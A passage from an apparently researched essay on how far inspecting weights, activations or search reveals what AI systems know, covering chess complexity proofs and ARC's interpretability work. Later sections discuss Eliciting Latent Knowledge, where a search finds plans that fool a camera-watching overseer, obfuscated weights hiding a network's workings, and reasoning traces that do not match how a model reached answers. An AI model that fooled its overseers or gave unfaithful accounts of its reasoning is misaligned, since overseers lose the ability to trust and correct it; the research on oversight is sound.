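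Work on factual recall also suggests that some useful computation takes place in a model's activations and leaves no mark in the text, since repeating "Let me think." several hundred times can improve an answer. Earlier studies had found no benefit from such filler, and Gekhman and colleagues note that later ones found a benefit only after training models to use it. The reasoning model they tested benefited without special training. They also cite reports of reasoning traces that omit steps needed for the answer or include steps that don't match how the model reached it.

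How reliably a trace records the model's work therefore depends on the task. When a model multiplies long numbers or writes a proof, later lines depend on earlier ones, and a reader can check each step. The reader can verify a finished proof even if the model found it by a different route from the one it describes. When a model picks a move or recalls a name, the trace may contain a cue, a false justification or nothing relevant. Editing the trace and running the model again is a more direct test, but it requires the full text. Chen and colleagues had no complete traces to edit for the other 13 models in the four-in-a-row tournament, since companies often return only summaries of what their models write.

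## What inspecting the weights can and cannot reveal

Someone who can't get a model's full reasoning trace may still be able to get its weights. Anyone can download the weights of Leela Chess Zero, KataGo and many language models. "Inspecting the weights" to learn what a system knows can refer to three different activities, which answer different questions.

### Reading, running and searching

A person can read a network's weights without running the network, much as one reads a program's source code. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) gives language models a network's weights as text and no way to run the network. Reading the weights can reveal properties that hold for every input, such as how far across the board a layer can carry information or what rule a kernel applies.

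A person can also run the network on one input and examine its activations with probes, patching or the logit lens. These methods can show what the network represents about one position, in which layer, and whether the output depends on it, but they cover only a single forward pass.

Running the whole program, including its search, takes the most computation of the options. It shows which move the program plays with a given amount of computation, and the search tree records the line that led to that move.

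In the two-move example, the search finds R without a hint. Someone who reads activations has to think to give the network the position after R. A reader of the weights is much like Cummins's driver, who must follow the directions to learn where they lead.

Inspecting the weights can't be clearly separated from running the program if the inspector can compute for as long as they like. The inspector could work through every forward pass of an 800-position search by hand, but that would only be a slow way of running the program. A claim that the weights reveal something therefore needs a limit on the inspector's computation, just as a claim that a program knows something needs a limit on the program's computation. The inspector should be able to get the answer with much less computation than the program uses.

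Researchers also rarely start from the weights. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that contrasting inner mechanisms with outward behaviour is misleading, because behaviour helps researchers decide what to explain. In KataGo's case, lost games exposed the weakness with ring-shaped groups, and researchers then compared the activations for complete and broken rings.

### A program whose verdicts nobody can read off

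Some programs have no general shortcut. The proof uses chess on $n \times n$ boards of any size, with one king per side, more of the other pieces, and no rule that ends long games as draws. The problem is to decide whether White can force a win from a given position.

A short program can solve it. The program lists every possible position and marks those in which White has given checkmate. It then goes through the list repeatedly, marking each position with White to move if at least one move leads to a marked position. It marks a position with Black to move if Black has a legal move and every legal move leads to a marked position. When a complete pass adds no new marks, the marked positions are exactly those from which White can force a win.

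Each square is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so apart from details such as castling rights there are at most $2 \times 13^{n^2}$ positions. The program therefore takes exponential time. The mathematician Aviezri Fraenkel explains that exponential time refers to how running time grows with the size of the most succinct description of the input. Here the input is one position, which can be written in only about $n^2$ symbols.

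The proof that no polynomial-time inspector can always read off this program's verdict has four steps.

1. Some problems take exponential time and can't be solved in polynomial time. To see why, imagine a program D that receives the text of any program, runs that program on its own text for $2^n$ steps, where $n$ is the length of the text, and gives the opposite answer. Suppose a polynomial-time program P always agreed with D. We could add meaningless comments to P until its text was long enough for P to finish within $2^n$ steps. D would then contradict P on that text, so P can't exist.
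2. In 1981, Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that generalised chess is complete for exponential time. This means that a computer can translate any exponential-time problem into a chess position in polynomial time, so that White can force a win exactly when the answer is yes. In their construction, a rook stores a true-or-false value by standing on one of two squares, where it blocks one queen's path and leaves another open.
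3. If a polynomial-time method could decide generalised chess, we could combine it with this translation to solve every exponential-time problem in polynomial time. Step 1 rules that out.
4. Suppose an inspector could always work out the marking program's verdict in polynomial time from its code and a position. The code is the same for every position, so the inspector's method would decide generalised chess in polynomial time, which step 3 rules out.

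Studying the code for years beforehand wouldn't help, because any finite set of notes would become part of the inspector's method, and the proof covers every method. The marking program is easy to understand, but there is no quick general way to extract its answers.

The huge number of possible chess games would not be enough to prove that chess has no easy winning strategy. Fraenkel points out that moderately sized games of nim have more possible moves than chess but still have a very easy winning strategy.

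### What the proof leaves open

A theorem about growing boards doesn't apply to ordinary chess, because its board is fixed and a finite table could answer every question about it. Fraenkel raises the possibility that ordinary chess has an easy strategy that nobody has found. If a draw rule limits games to a polynomial number of moves, a program can search them with a polynomial amount of memory. The argument would then need the further assumption, which most computer scientists accept, that some problems solvable with polynomial memory take more than polynomial time.

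The proof also concerns the worst case. It shows that every fast inspector fails on some positions, but one might still succeed on nearly all the positions that come up in games.

Trained weights also differ from the marking program in that they can store the results of earlier computation. Michie's stored prime counts illustrate how much time this can save. The theorem rules out a single fast method for all boards, but not a separate network for each board size, with more weights for larger boards and different stored results in each.

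The argument also does not rule out learning general facts by inspection. Anyone who reads Shannon's evaluation function can see, without working out any games, that it counts a queen as nine pawns. An inspector might similarly hope to learn what a network scores highly or in which kinds of position it makes mistakes.

If an engine searches 800 positions per move, an inspector with the same computer can rerun the search. The hardness result matters more when the inspector can do far less computation than the searcher, or has to answer for many positions at once.

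### Deducing a network's average behaviour

*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) notes that one can write a simple rule for generating mathematics problems and measure how often GPT-5.6 solves them, but nobody can currently predict that rate by analysing the model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, wants to make such predictions possible.

The work goes back to *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a 2022 paper by Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu. Filan (2023), who interviewed Xu, says the paper is about formalising heuristic mathematical reasoning. A heuristic argument assumes quantities are independent until someone points out a connection between them.

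Suppose a circuit receives three random bits and outputs 1 if the pair $(x_1, x_2)$ and the pair $(x_2, x_3)$ both contain only 1s. Each pair does so with probability 1/4, so treating the pairs as independent gives an estimate of $1/4 \times 1/4 = 1/16$. The true probability is 1/8, because the output is 1 exactly when all three bits are 1. The estimate is wrong because both pairs contain $x_2$. Once someone points this out, we can correct the estimate without testing any inputs, because $x_2$ is 1 half the time, and the other two bits are then both 1 a quarter of the time.

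ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains why such deductions could be valuable. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If analysis shows that they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples in total, while observing all three conditions together would take about $10^{18}$.

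ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it is deduced from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on a hundred tested inputs, but the only available argument gives an estimated average of zero. A mechanistic estimator uses the observed outputs for those hundred inputs and keeps its estimate of zero for the rest. Concluding that the network always outputs 1 would require an explanation of why it does.

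ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$, given a question $c$ and a random input $x$. The estimator $G$ also receives an explanation $\pi$ of the network's structure, which may be about as long as the weights. In roughly the time it takes to run the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times, it should achieve

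$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x M_\theta(c,x))^2\big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x M_\theta(c,x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the average squared error of an estimate from $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples. The conjecture averages over many questions because an explanation of a single figure could just state the figure. It doesn't require accuracy on every question, since $c$ might be the code of any program, and ARC considers predicting worst-case programs without advice "too much to ask for". So the conjecture doesn't make the kind of demand that the marking program shows is impossible to meet.

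### From ten weights to 432

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) tests how well people can understand small trained networks. It works through three, the smallest with ten weights. That network receives two numbers, $x_0$ and then $x_1$, and has to pick the position of the smaller one.

In an ideal version that ARC built by hand, every weight is +1 or −1. After the first number, $x_0$, the network's two neurons hold $\max(0, x_0)$ and $\max(0, -x_0)$. After the second, $x_1$, they hold $\max(0, x_1-x_0)$ and $\max(0, x_0-x_1)$. The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, which equals $x_1-x_0$, and the score for the second position is the negative of this. The network therefore picks the first position exactly when $x_0$ is smaller than $x_1$. We can deduce this from the weights without trying any numbers.

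The trained network is slightly less accurate. It decides by the sign of $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$, where the positive coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ take different values in six regions of the plane. Errors come only from the two regions around the line $x_0=x_1$, where the coefficients differ by about one part in $2^{11}$. The boundary between the network's two answers therefore makes an angle of about $2^{-12}$ radians with the correct line on each side of the origin. The network is wrong inside these two thin wedges, which make up a fraction

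$$\frac{2 \times 2^{-12}}{2\pi} = \frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

of all directions. This is very close to the measured error rate, and sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to find it.

Checking regions one by one soon becomes impractical, because their number grows exponentially with the number of steps in the computation. For a network with 32 weights, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. It failed with a network of 432 weights that finds the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC worked out roughly what 5 of that network's 16 neurons compute. One tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. This was enough to design a larger network by hand with 99% accuracy, but not to deduce the accuracy of the trained one. So a partial understanding of a network may not be enough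 to predict its accuracy.

### Larger networks with random weights

ARC has had more success with larger networks whose weights are random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. The method tracks the activations' averages, how pairs of them vary together, and sometimes relations among three or four of them.

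With 256 neurons per layer, their best methods outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The methods are particularly good at estimating the probability of rare events. In a four-layer test, one of them estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 to within 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling with that much computation would usually produce no such event. ARC is also running a contest to improve these methods, with a total prize pool of at least $100,000 according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

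However, a network with random weights has learned nothing, so these results show that deduction can beat sampling when there is no knowledge to find. Wu and colleagues regard trained networks as a key open challenge. They also conjecture that one could estimate how often one chess network beats another, without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of the networks' strategies. Nobody has done anything close to this. Search would probably make it harder, because search applies the same weights repeatedly. ARC expects networks that reuse their weights at each step to be much harder to analyse, since they can develop more complicated structure.

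### Objections to reading finished weights

Someone could also disguise how a network works. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be obfuscated so well that no polynomial-time observer can tell which of several equally long programs with the same behaviour it came from. Someone inspecting obfuscated weights might therefore not be able to tell whether the original network looked ahead or used stored patterns. Ordinary training doesn't deliberately obfuscate networks, but ARC wants methods that would work even if a network's weights hid its workings.

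In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC proposes to watch the training and record each piece of structure as it appears. For AlphaZero, the record might include a very short program that describes the network completely, since the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed in principle determine all its weights. But that program takes as long to run as the original training, so ARC suggests adding longer programs that run faster, which again uses more storage to save time. ARC also admits that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to identify and use such structure.

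Another objection is that some of a network's behaviour can't be explained by looking only inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world that its weights reflect. ARC's answer is to learn facts about the inputs by sampling, and to use deduction only for how the network responds to them. This seems reasonable because training may select weights that look good to people for the wrong reasons, whereas nobody has optimised the facts of the world to look good. The problem hardly arises for AlphaZero, because it learned without human games, so everything it learned should follow from the rules and the training procedure.

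Christiano describes the programme as two bets. He thinks the first, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. Even success wouldn't give people a readable account of what a network knows, since ARC expects its explanations to be as large as the network and possibly just as incomprehensible.

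### An overseer who wants to know what the searcher knows

An average over many inputs is of limited use to an overseer who has to approve one plan. The overseer would like to know everything relevant that the system knows about that plan. In posts from around 2019, Christiano tried to define an overseer who knows all this, and called the property universality. Roughly, someone who learned both the overseer's beliefs and the system's should always be willing to rely on the overseer's. This must hold for every reasonable way of attributing beliefs to the system.

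An overseer who ran the two-move program's network only on the present position would fail this test, because they would favour A and then change their mind on learning that the search had found R. An overseer who also read the search tree would pass, at least for this move.

Whether an overseer can match what a program knows depends on which attributions of knowledge are reasonable. If we attribute beliefs at Newell's knowledge level, the marking program believes the correct result for every chess position, and the hardness proof shows that no polynomial-time overseer can match it. If we count only what a program has worked out so far, the overseer needs to match only the computation already done. Universality is therefore a more realistic goal if the attribution includes a search budget.

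Even then, the overseer may be unable to interpret what the system has computed. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, addresses this problem. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A network predicts what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and a search looks for a sequence whose predicted video looks good. The search might choose actions that let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look fine, although the network might have represented the theft to predict it.

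The report considers training a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can supply correct answers only for cases they understand. A reporter that translates what the predictor has represented would get all of these cases right, but so would one that works out what a person watching the video would believe. The two give different answers only when the video would fool a person, which is when the overseer needs help. Preferring the simpler reporter doesn't solve the problem, because imitating a person might be simpler than translating the concepts of a very different predictor.

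Probes for chess moves don't have this difficulty, since researchers can check them against a puzzle's known solution. The search also makes the problem worse, because it compares many plans by how good their predicted outcomes look and so tends to find plans that look better than they are.

The problem may be solvable despite the hardness proof, because the reporter only has to report what the predictor has already computed. A more serious objection is that the predictor may have no representation that matches what people mean by the diamond being there. Its closest concept might agree with ours in ordinary cases and differ in strange ones. Another objection is that the report sets too high a standard, since it rejects any method for which anyone can describe a plausible failure. Real networks may be easier to interpret than the worst imaginable ones.

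In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano described an alternative to translating the predictor's concepts. One would explain why the predictor normally predicts that the cameras will show a diamond, then flag any case in which it makes the same prediction for a different reason. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* adds that finding explanations becomes a search problem once there is a formal definition of an explanation and a way to check one.

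Both conditions have proved hard to meet. David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, writes in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that it was always somewhat unclear what would count as explaining a model's behaviour well enough. According to ARC's 2026 overview, nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold while ARC studies why models perform well at all.

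### What researchers have learned from each kind of inspection

From code or weights, with no input:

- the value of each piece in a hand-written evaluation function such as Shannon's;
- how far information can travel through Leela Zero's network, and therefore which distant stones its early layers can't take into account;
- the rules by which the Sokoban agent extends, erases and chooses between routes, although researchers also needed activations to learn what its channels represent.

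From activations on particular inputs:

- whether a Hex network represents a bridge on a given board;
- which channel in Leela Zero carries information about a nearby ladder breaker;
- the later moves that Leela's network represents in a chess puzzle, including winning lines that its final layers override;
- the route that the Sokoban agent has planned for a particular level.

From running the program with its search, or playing against it:

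- how many positions Leela must search before it plays a winning move that its network ranks too low;
- KataGo's weakness with ring-shaped groups, and how much of it remains when KataGo searches millions of positions;
- the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which the system found on the third day of its run.
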